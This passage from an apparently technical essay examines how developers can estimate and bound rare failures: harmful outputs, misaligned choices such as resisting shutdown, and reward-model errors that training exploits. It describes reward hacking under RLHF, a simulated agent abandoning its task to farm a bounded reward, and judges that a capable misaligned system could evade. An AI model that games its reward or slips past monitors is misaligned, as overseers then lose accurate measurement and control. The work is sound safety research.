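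To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score is −2.6 for one in a million and −2.2 for one in 10,000, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. They then extend the line to a fraction of 1/n to get the score they expect from the worst of n queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

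Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, as the number of queries grows tenfold. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast p is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence containing a key fact as a stand-in for harmful answers, because a single run of the tested model gives the sentence's exact probability. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. Another test used 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option,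 such as resisting shutdown.

For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: p of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
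| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: p of the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts with p above 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The log-normal fit underestimated the worst misuse query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Its mean and standard deviation come mostly from ordinary queries, which carry little information about the most dangerous ones. When Jones and colleagues combined the misaligned-choice questions in groups of ten, though, the two methods did about equally well.

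In misuse forecasts from 900 queries to a deployment of 90,000, the line came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across the worst-query tests, it did so 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts like these are useful for planning, but they don't put an upper bound on the risk.

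Extreme value theory does not explain why the line is better than the log-normal fit, because the exponential tail that the line assumes and the normal distribution both belong to the Gumbel class. If the scores were normal, a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 points would put the one-in-100,000 score at 4.6 standard deviations, above the true value of 4.3. The line would therefore overestimate, which is the safer error. Jones and colleagues did find slight overestimates that grew with the length of the forecast in a separate experiment on choosing between models for generating attacks. If the scores had a power-law tail, the line would underestimate.

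A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced the fixed sentence with sampled answers, which counted as harmful if they contained a keyword. In some cases, no evaluation query had more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer, but at least one deployment query did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases. The test extrapolated to at most a hundred times as many queries as were used in evaluation.

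The contamination proof still applies, because a rare phrase that always produces a harmful answer does not affect the ten highest scores if no evaluation query contains it.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a small p by plain sampling takes many samples. If a chatbot answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 tries, estimating that rate to within 10% takes about a million answers. Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing from a different policy that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference between the two policies.

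Let Q(y) be the probability of answer y under the original policy and R(y) its probability under the other policy, called the proposal. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

q = Σ Q(y)·h(y) = Σ R(y)·[Q(y)/R(y)]·h(y).

The second sum is an average over answers drawn from R, in which each harmful answer counts as Q(y)/R(y) and each harmless one as zero.

Suppose the proposal gives the harmful answer half the time, while the original policy gives it once in 10,000 tries. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A hundred draws from the proposal contain about 50 harmful answers, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, which matches the original policy's rate. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Sampling the original policy directly would take about a million answers to reach the same precision.

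Now suppose there is a second kind of harmful answer, which the original policy gives nine times in 10,000 and the proposal only once in a million. The true rate of harmful answers is then 0.001. In 99.99% of batches of 100, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is still about 0.0001, with the same small standard error of 10%. In the remaining batches, that answer has a weight of 900 and the estimate is about 9, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The estimates average out to the correct value, but almost every one is ten times too low. If the proposal never gives the second kind, the average is too low as well.

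Developers could draw half of the answers from the original policy, so that no weight could exceed 2. But the second kind of failure would then appear only once in about 2,200 draws, less often than under plain sampling. Importance sampling therefore saves work only on the kinds of failure that the proposal favors, so developers need to know roughly what they are looking for.

### Testing it on harmful answers

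In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built their proposals from the model under test. They partly removed a direction in its internal activations associated with refusing requests, which made the model comply more often. In some settings, the altered model writes only the first few tokens and the original model finishes the answer, so the weights depend only on the opening. They could also mix the two models' probabilities at each token, which makes every answer possible but not necessarily likely. If the original model has a share of one half, the weight of a 100-token answer can still be as large as 2¹⁰⁰.

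The researchers tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

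The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained nothing harmful, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000, where a missed region would do the most damage. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, plain sampling would need about 200 billion answers to produce one harmful answer on average.

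Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero to 0.14. Plain sampling on a subset of 100 requests confirmed that wording mattered. With 100 tries per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most harmful rewordings.

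Angell and colleagues used these estimates to forecast the highest harm probability among n unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 1% of evaluation queries exceed τ, the chance for 100 new queries is 63%. When they used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70%, the forecasts closely matched the results.

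This task is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula doesn't extrapolate the tail, so if no evaluation query exceeds τ, it predicts zero risk for any number of new queries. If the split was between individual rewordings, nearly every unseen query also had a closely related query in the evaluation set.

### Estimating from a model's internals

Importance sampling still has to produce examples of the event, which is sometimes infeasible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that applies SHA-256 to its input, producing a 256-bit hash designed to be impossible to reverse. No feasible search will find an input with a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that hash. Wu and Hilton wanted similar estimates for neural networks.

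They used language models with one, two and four layers and inputs made of independently chosen tokens. The event was a given token getting the highest logit, which is the model's score for a possible next token. They measured the tokens' probabilities with 4.3 billion samples, chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method roughly 65,536 runs of the model.

Their main method that doesn't use search splits each internal activation into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the model outputs a token only when both parts take values that each occur once in 10,000 times. The sample would contain six or seven examples of each, which make about 43 pairs that produce the token, so the estimate is 43 in 4.3 billion, or 10⁻⁸. The estimate is correct if the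 parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still tend to be extreme together. If that raised the true probability to 10⁻⁶, the estimate would be 100 times too low, and the original sample would most likely contain no activation that produces the token to reveal the error.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the loss p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. The loss is 0 when the estimate is exact, 1.4 when it is ten times too high and 6.7 when it is ten times too low.

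| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the token's logit deficit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian fit, which is closest to what a developer would do with a sample of scores, barely improved on the constant guess. Recombining activations did better than the Gaussian fit but worse than importance sampling, even with extra samples. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption. The reported losses also make the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have.

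*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests a different method on the same benchmark. The method starts with a population of simulated activations, discards those furthest from producing the token, copies and perturbs the rest, and repeats. If one in ten survives each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. Estimates from recombined activations were too high on average. This method's estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token.

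The method has to assume how the activations are distributed, including in the tail. Parulekar and Liu chose a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution for each coordinate. In matched tuning runs, a Gaussian typically gave about five times the loss of the Student-t. Even so, some estimates were far too low, especially for hexadecimal inputs, which the researchers traced to a mismatch between the assumed and actual tails. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

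The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm calculates approximate means, covariances and higher-order corrections to a Gaussian shape, layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. It beat the alternatives for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

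This is the clearest demonstration that a model's weights can reveal what a sample doesn't contain. But the guarantees cover only random networks, in which activations stay close to Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect trained networks to require extra information, such as a record of their training. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center's general goal is only to match sampling in the worst case, though it expects to do much better on real trained networks.

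The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, partly by using a mathematically defined function that scores how good outputs are. A reward model is such a function, so these methods might one day estimate the tail of U from the reward model's weights. But estimating the tail of the proxy's error, X = U − V, would also require a formula for V, and developers use a proxy because they don't have one.

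### What a search can prove

Developers can also look for large errors directly by optimizing text against the reward model. To refute a tail bound, they must find an answer whose probability is higher than the bound allows for an error of that size.

Suppose the proxy's error X is claimed to satisfy P(X > x) ≤ e^(−x) for answers to a certain prompt. Errors above 50 would then have a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻²². The base policy is a language model, so developers can calculate the exact probability it gives to any answer. If a search finds an answer with an error above 50 and a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the bound is false. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁵ answers to find that one. An answer with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ wouldn't refute the bound, although training might still reach that answer.

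*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses a directed search to estimate the probability that a model will reproduce a text almost word for word. The search gives a guaranteed lower bound using about as much compute as 20 samples, in a case where plain sampling needed thousands of samples to reach a stable estimate. The probabilities of different outputs add up, so each new near-verbatim output the search finds raises the lower bound. An upper bound would require the search to account for nearly all of the probability, which is impossible for long answers.

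A failed search is stronger evidence that there is no fault if the search was more likely to find one that existed. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that the reward model has a serious fault. If their search would find such a fault 90% of the time and it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 9%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%.

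Developers can measure this success rate by planting known faults in copies of the reward model. If the search finds all of 30 planted faults, the 3/n bound limits its miss rate to 10%, but only for faults like the planted ones. On the rare-token benchmark, the search-based methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, although brute-force sampling had already shown that those tokens occur.

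Searches of reward models can fail in the same way, as the string search by Tiwari and colleagues did. The unsuccessful token-swapping search by Kwa and colleagues is hard to interpret because nobody measured how often it finds extreme scores when they exist.

### Would the forecasts work for a reward model in training?

In all the successful forecasts, the queries covered came from the same source as the evaluation queries, a program or judge could recognize the event, and nobody was optimizing for it.

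Best-of-N preserves the first condition because its candidates come from the base policy. Forecasts for individual prompts would also add information that the 3/n bound lacks, because that bound averages over prompts. If the worst of 100,000 prompts gets a bad answer one time in 60, best-of-100 could return a bad answer to that prompt up to 81% of the time. Reinforcement learning breaks the first condition because it changes the policy. Developers can repeat the forecast after each round of training, but each forecast describes the current policy rather than the next one.

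Proxy errors are harder to recognize than a fixed sentence or a keyword, because someone has to judge true utility. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, a true error rate of one in a million will look about 100 times too high. If the judge shares the reward model's blind spots, the estimate will be too low no matter how many answers the developers sample. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behavior that their judge misses.

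The third condition is the most fragile. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and the rewording experiment shows that a little adaptation is enough, since choosing the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings often raised the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Training applies far more optimization pressure than this selection does. In the importance-sampling example, the proposal gives an answer half the time that the original model gives once in 10,000 samples. A policy can do the same at a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the original, less than half of what the cautious summarization run reached.

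So even a perfect estimate of the base policy's error rate would give developers much less protection in KL-limited training than in best-of-N.

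## Assumptions and design limits that would bound the tail

Even if a sample can't reveal the tail of a proxy's errors, developers may know something about it in advance. For example, they don't need data to know that a bathroom scale whose dial stops at 150 kg will never read 300 kg. For a proxy, such knowledge could come from how the score is computed, how smoothly it varies, what shape its errors have, how those errors arise, or how similar proxies behaved.

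### Capping the score

The simplest design limit replaces U with a capped score, min(U, c). Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because no policy can then have an average reward above c. But a cap on U limits the error X only if utility has a lower limit. If a harmful answer can have a utility of −1,000, a cap of 5 still allows an error of 1,005.

Capping also creates ties, which can help best-of-N. Suppose the cap is the score that the top 1% of ordinary answers reach, and best-of-N breaks ties at random. Then no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy, however large N is. As N grows, best-of-N approaches the top-1% quantilizer described earlier, so 30,000 clean answers again limit bad answers to 1%. But developers can no longer use the score to tell good answers from better ones above the cap.

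In KL-penalized training, the protection from capping the score at c depends on the penalty's strength, β. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(U/β)/Z, where U is the answer's score and Z is the base policy's average of e^(U/β). Z is at least e^(m/β), where m is the base policy's average score, so no answer becomes more than e^((c − m)/β) times as likely. If the cap is one point above the average, this limit is 148 when β = 0.2 and about 10⁸⁷ when β = 0.005.

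### Squashing the score

A strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−U)), squeezes every score between 0 and 1 but, as noted earlier, doesn't change which answers best-of-N picks. (Rounding can create a few ties, since 32-bit arithmetic turns the sigmoid of anything above about 17 into exactly 1.)

Squashing does affect reinforcement learning, but developers have to squash each score separately. Kwa and colleagues consider squashing the average score instead and subtracting a KL penalty. When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can bring the squashed average close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. The near-optimal policies therefore stay close to the base policy and gain almost no utility.

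Either transformation can also distort a reward that was already correct. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the reward, the agent is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Experiments with bounded rewards

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several transformations of the same reward model's scores. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A judge model compared the trained policy's answers with its answers before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

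| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | none | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | move with the average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a high reference score | upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

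Clipping failed completely, perhaps because its limits rise as training raises the average. Fixed ceilings worked better, and lower ones reduced reward hacking more. The min-max version did well for one pass through the data but declined during a second, while the sigmoid version continued to do well.

The sigmoid's upper limit can't explain that success by itself. The base policy's average shaped score is 0.5 by symmetry, and the KL penalty weight was 0.005, so the formula above allows some answers to become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to stabilizing the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future reward and that becomes unstable when rewards are very large. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the original score, and fell to about 62%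 with the sigmoid.

Clipping made little difference in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained a small model on grade-school math with a learned reward. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% across six settings, with no clear trend, and the run without clipping tied for the best result.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which a proven limit on reward didn't prevent failure. A simulated agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for finishing, it earned a reward at each step for reducing three artificial needs, each of which started at 0.5. The step reward was the decrease in D, the sum of the squared needs. Over an episode, the step rewards add up to the starting D minus the final D, which is at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

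Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. Agents trained with PPO solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with this action and in 71 of 80 without it. But on each of the 200 layouts checked, some path that solved the task earned more than 0.75, so abandoning the task was never the best policy. The limit on reward was correct, but training didn't find the policies that earned the most under it. In one setting, subtracting 0.1 points for each reset restored success in every run.

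### A limit from the last layer

Some reward models have a built-in limit. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for analyzing reward models, reports that those based on Llama, Mistral and Gemma-2 usually end by normalizing a vector h of d numbers, taking a weighted sum and adding a constant b. A common normalization is RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It divides each entry by the vector's root mean square and multiplies the result by a learned gain gᵢ.

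Write zᵢ for the entries before the gains apply. Dividing by the root mean square makes their squares add up to exactly d. With head weights wᵢ, the score is

U = b + Σ wᵢgᵢzᵢ = b + Σ ωᵢzᵢ,

where ωᵢ = wᵢgᵢ are the effective weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|U − b| ≤ ‖ω‖·√(Σ zᵢ²) = ‖ω‖·√d.

The gains have to be included because unequal gains turn the sphere of normalized vectors into an ellipsoid, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses a simpler bound on the length of the normalized vector, √d times the largest gain. If the head weights are all equal and every gain is 1 except one, which is 10, this bound makes the limit on the score almost ten times too high.

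For d = 4,096, the score always lies within 64‖ω‖ of b. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate this limit without sampling, and it holds for every text and every policy. To judge whether it is tight, suppose the entries zᵢ are uncorrelated over ordinary answers, with mean 0 and variance 1. The score's standard deviation is then ‖ω‖, so the limit is 64 standard deviations from the mean.

A limit of 64 standard deviations is too loose to help much with best-of-N. For the power law with a = 3, it would cut off scores above about 57, which only one output in 180,000 exceeds. In a search through a million candidates, the highest score would fall from about 100 to 57, while a Gaussian with the same standard deviation would reach only about 4.

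The limit helps more at very small KL divergences. By Bennett's inequality, a bound for variables with a known variance and maximum, a policy 0.02 nats from the base policy can raise the average score by at most about half a standard deviation. With the unlimited power law, the average could rise by about 17 standard deviations at the same divergence. But even with the limit, the average can rise by about 11 standard deviations at 1 nat. At 8.3 nats, every answer could have the maximum score, because up to one ordinary answer in 4,097 could already have it. The limit therefore rules out the most extreme policies in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, but gives little protection at the divergences that many real runs reach.

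Normalization also doesn't determine the tail's shape below the limit. If the normalized vectors were spread evenly over the sphere, the scores would be almost exactly Gaussian, but if they cluster in certain directions, the scores can follow a power law nearly up to the limit. Like a cap, normalization restricts U rather than X.

### Smoothness

If similar answers always had similar errors, ordinary variation between answers could not produce extreme errors. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L·‖a − b‖ for all a and b. If Z is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, then for every positive t,

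P( f(Z) − E[f(Z)] > t ) ≤ e^(−t²/(2L²)).

This result, called Gaussian concentration, holds in any number of dimensions. It would give the developers the certificate they want, with a stated constant and no limit on depth. But it requires Gaussian inputs, an error that is Lipschitz in those inputs, and a known, fairly small L.

An image generator that turns Gaussian noise into pictures through a smooth network could meet the first requirement. A chatbot can also compute its answers from random noise, but a tiny change in the noise can replace one word with another and change the rest of the answer, so its answers aren't even a continuous function of the noise.

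The error will normally be Lipschitz only if true utility also varies smoothly. A network may represent "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" very similarly, even though one can be good advice and the other fatal.

The third requirement is hard to meet because known bounds on L are usually enormous. *Hista and Numca* uses the standard bound for one step: a matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound for the whole network. If each of 32 layers can at most double a difference, the bound on L is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, far worse than the limit from the last layer. The true L may be much smaller, but comparing sampled pairs of inputs gives only a lower bound on it, since the function may be steeper elsewhere.

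Even a valid concentration bound applies only to the base policy. The linear reward model in the training section meets all three conditions, with L = 1, but training could push its errors far beyond the bound.

### Formal verification

Formal verification can sometimes prove much tighter limits. A verifier starts with a set of allowed inputs and computes a guaranteed range for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes x, another computes −x, and the output is their sum. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges would compute a range of −2 to 2. Better verifiers also track how neurons depend on each other and split difficult cases into smaller ones. This takes much more computation, and Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete even for networks of rectified linear units.

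The best-known successful certificates cover small networks for aircraft collision avoidance and image classifiers under slight changes to the pixels. Certificates for language models have mostly covered small networks or small edits, such as replacing words with synonyms. A useful certificate for a reward model would have to cover every answer a policy might write, which is a much larger set. The last-layer limit covers all of them, but it is loose because it ignores the earlier layers.

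Some reward models give very high scores to worthless text, such as the optimized gibberish that scored 43.8 in an earlier experiment. Even better verifiers couldn't prove a low maximum for these models. Verifying a limit on X would also require a formula for true utility. For some tasks, such as writing computer-checked proofs, developers have something close to that formula and can score outputs with the checker itself.

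### Hazard rates and log-concavity

Instead of limiting the error's size, developers could assume something about the shape of its distribution. The hazard rate at x is the density divided by the probability of exceeding x:

h(x) = f(x) / P(X > x).

An exponential distribution with scale 1 has a constant hazard rate of 1. A Gaussian's hazard rate keeps rising, while a power law's is a/x, which falls toward zero as x grows. The hazard rate of a log-concave density never falls.

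If the hazard rate never falls, developers can safely extrapolate from an ordinary sample to errors far rarer than any it contains, because each further tenfold drop in probability requires no larger an increase in error size than the previous one. In a standard Gaussian, one error in ten exceeds 1.28 and one in a hundred exceeds 2.33, a difference of 1.05. The threshold that one error in a million exceeds is therefore at most 2.33 + 4 × 1.05, or about 6.5, compared with the true value of 4.8. A sample of 30,000 is enough to estimate the first two thresholds to within a few hundredths.

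Log-concavity also guarantees that a higher score is never bad news, provided the error is independent of utility. Suppose utility is either 0 or 1. Observing a score s multiplies the odds that utility is 1 by

f(s − 1) / f(s).

For a standard Gaussian error, this factor is e^(s − 1/2), which keeps growing with s. For the power law with a = 3, it is (s/(s − 1))⁴, which falls from 16 at s = 2 to 1.5 at s = 10 and 1.04 at s = 100. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error's density is log-concave, expected utility never falls as the score rises, for any distribution of utility over a bounded range. For any positive, continuous error density that isn't log-concave, they can construct a two-valued utility whose expected value falls somewhere as the score rises.

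*Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for light tails with a finite-sample guarantee, which it obtains by restricting the problem. A distribution counts as light-tailed if its hazard rate never falls. It counts as heavy-tailed only if its hazard rate falls at a rate of at least α throughout an interval containing at least a fraction ρ of the probability. The test also requires a density that never increases and quantiles that change smoothly, except at the very end of the tail.

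The test sorts the sample and cuts it into intervals with equal numbers of draws. Let L(y) be the width of these intervals per unit of probability at rank y, and L′(y) its derivative. For an exponential, L/L′ is 1 − y. For the power law with a = 3, it is 0.75·(1 − y), because the intervals widen faster. The test reports a heavy tail if its estimate of L/L′ falls too far below 1 − y. It is correct at least 90% of the time for distributions of the two permitted types.

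The sample size needed for this guarantee grows at least as fast as k³·ln k, where k is at least 4/ρ. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 400 million draws for ρ = 1% and 10²¹ for ρ = one in a million. In simulations with 51 million and 300 million draws, Aliakbarpour and colleagues could distinguish half of a Gaussian from a shifted power law. They used k = 32, and the test leaves out the last intervals, roughly the top 3% of the distribution.

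The test's guarantee doesn't cover the contaminated distribution from the impossibility proof. When one part in ten million of the power law is mixed into a standard Gaussian, the hazard rate rises until the error is about 5.5 and then falls, but only about two draws in 100 million lie beyond that point. The mixture isn't light-tailed, but it doesn't qualify as heavy-tailed for any practical ρ either. With ρ low enough to include it, the test would need about 10²⁶ draws.

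Aliakbarpour and colleagues also prove that testing requires the heavy part to form a single interval. They cut an exponential distribution into many tiny pieces and rearrange the probability inside some of them, so the hazard rate falls in scattered places that together cover a large share of the distribution. With few enough draws per piece, no test can do appreciably better than guessing. These distributions wouldn't worry a developer, though, because each piece keeps its original probability and very large errors are almost exactly as rare as before.

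### Knowing how the errors arise

Instead of testing the tail's shape, developers might argue that it is light because of how the errors arise. As the section on simulations showed, a sum of light-tailed errors has a light tail, but a product may not. If ten independent factors each multiply an error by e^(0.3Z), where Z is a standard Gaussian, the result is lognormal with σ = 0.95, which is heavy-tailed. The last layer of a typical reward model adds features together, but many earlier layers multiply activations by one another, so the additive argument covers only the final step.

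Nobody has a theory of which texts a trained reward model will overrate that is comparable to the physics that rules out exploding coins.

Developers would also need to know which answers have the errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that optimizing for error activates features that people dislike, so large errors come with low utility. They suggest that researchers might be able to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences. This would justify the independence assumption by design, but they leave it as an idea for future work.

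### Pooling prompts and reward models

Developers could combine evidence from many prompts or reward models, as hydrologists combine records from many rain gauges. A thousand answers to each of 500 prompts give half a million draws. If none shows a particular fault, developers can bound its average rate at about one in 170,000. Extending that bound to a new prompt requires exchangeability, which means that the probability of any pattern of results stays the same if the prompts are swapped. Nothing known beforehand can mark the new prompt as different.

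Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. On four of the tasks, none of the models ranked worse-than-average answers at the top. If the 13 were a random sample of reward models, the share that fail on one such task would be at most 21%, with 95% confidence. Treating all 52 pairs of model and task as exchangeable would lower that limit to 5.6%. But on the fifth task, writing short programs, 6 of the 13 models (46%) failed, far more than either limit.

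Reward models also often share training data or starting networks, so 13 of them provide less evidence than 13 independent ones. The same problem affects developers who require several reward models to agree. If two models each overrate one answer in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both overrate the same answer once in 100 million. If they learned the same mistake, both could overrate the same answer once in 10,000. Proving the lower rate by sampling would take about 300 million checks without a shared error. Fu and colleagues tested a related method that averages the weights of five reward models. Its win rate was 60.7% after one pass through the data but declined during a second.

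Optimization breaks exchangeability too, because training changes the answers and developers don't choose their next reward model at random.

### Prior arguments and failure-free tests

Engineers who certify safety-critical software face the same problem. For some aircraft systems, the target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing therefore can't establish such reliability. They added that running several independently written versions doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would have to establish that the versions fail independently.

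Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They showed that if engineers start with no useful prior knowledge and a program runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If every rate of bad answers from the chatbot between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after n clean answers, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With n = 30,000, this probability is 50% for the next 30,000 answers and 0.3% for the next ten million.

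Better predictions need evidence other than testing, such as a review of the design. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues developed in a 2011 paper, combines such evidence with tests without requiring a complete prior. Suppose reviewers are confident, with probability θ, that a reward model has no fault of a certain kind, but have no opinion about how common the fault would be if it existed. The analyst then assumes whichever rate q gives the worst result. After n clean answers, the probability that a search through N candidates includes a faulty one is at most the largest value, over all q, of

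(1 − θ)·(1 − q)ⁿ·[1 − (1 − q)^N] / [θ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q)ⁿ].

The numerator is the probability that the fault exists, does not appear in any of the n tests, and then appears in the search. The worst q is intermediate, because the tests would have caught a fault with a very high q and the search would miss one with a very low q. With n = 30,000, the bounds are as follows.

| Candidates searched | θ = 90% | θ = 99% |
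|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.012% |
| 30,000 | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8% | 0.87% |
| no limit | 10% | 1% |

For a search of 1,000, the tests reduce the reviewers' 10% doubt to about one in 800. For a search of a million, they barely reduce it, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the review. (The candidates for all users count toward the total if developers want the chance of ever encountering the fault.)

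Reviewers also need a basis for θ. To support a θ of 90% at 95% confidence from experience alone, they would need about 30 reward models that are exchangeable with the new one and known to be free of the fault.

A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so "no fault" means that no possible text triggers the fault. For errors like overrated gibberish, this is probably false. Reviewers could make a weaker claim, for example that q is at most one in a trillion. That works almost as well for best-of-N, since it adds at most one in a billion to the risk of a 1,000-candidate search. But in training with a limit of 10 nats, even a rate of one in a trillion allows up to 39% bad answers. To keep the worst case at 1%, reviewers would have to justify a rate below about 10⁻⁴³⁶, which no record of past projects could support.
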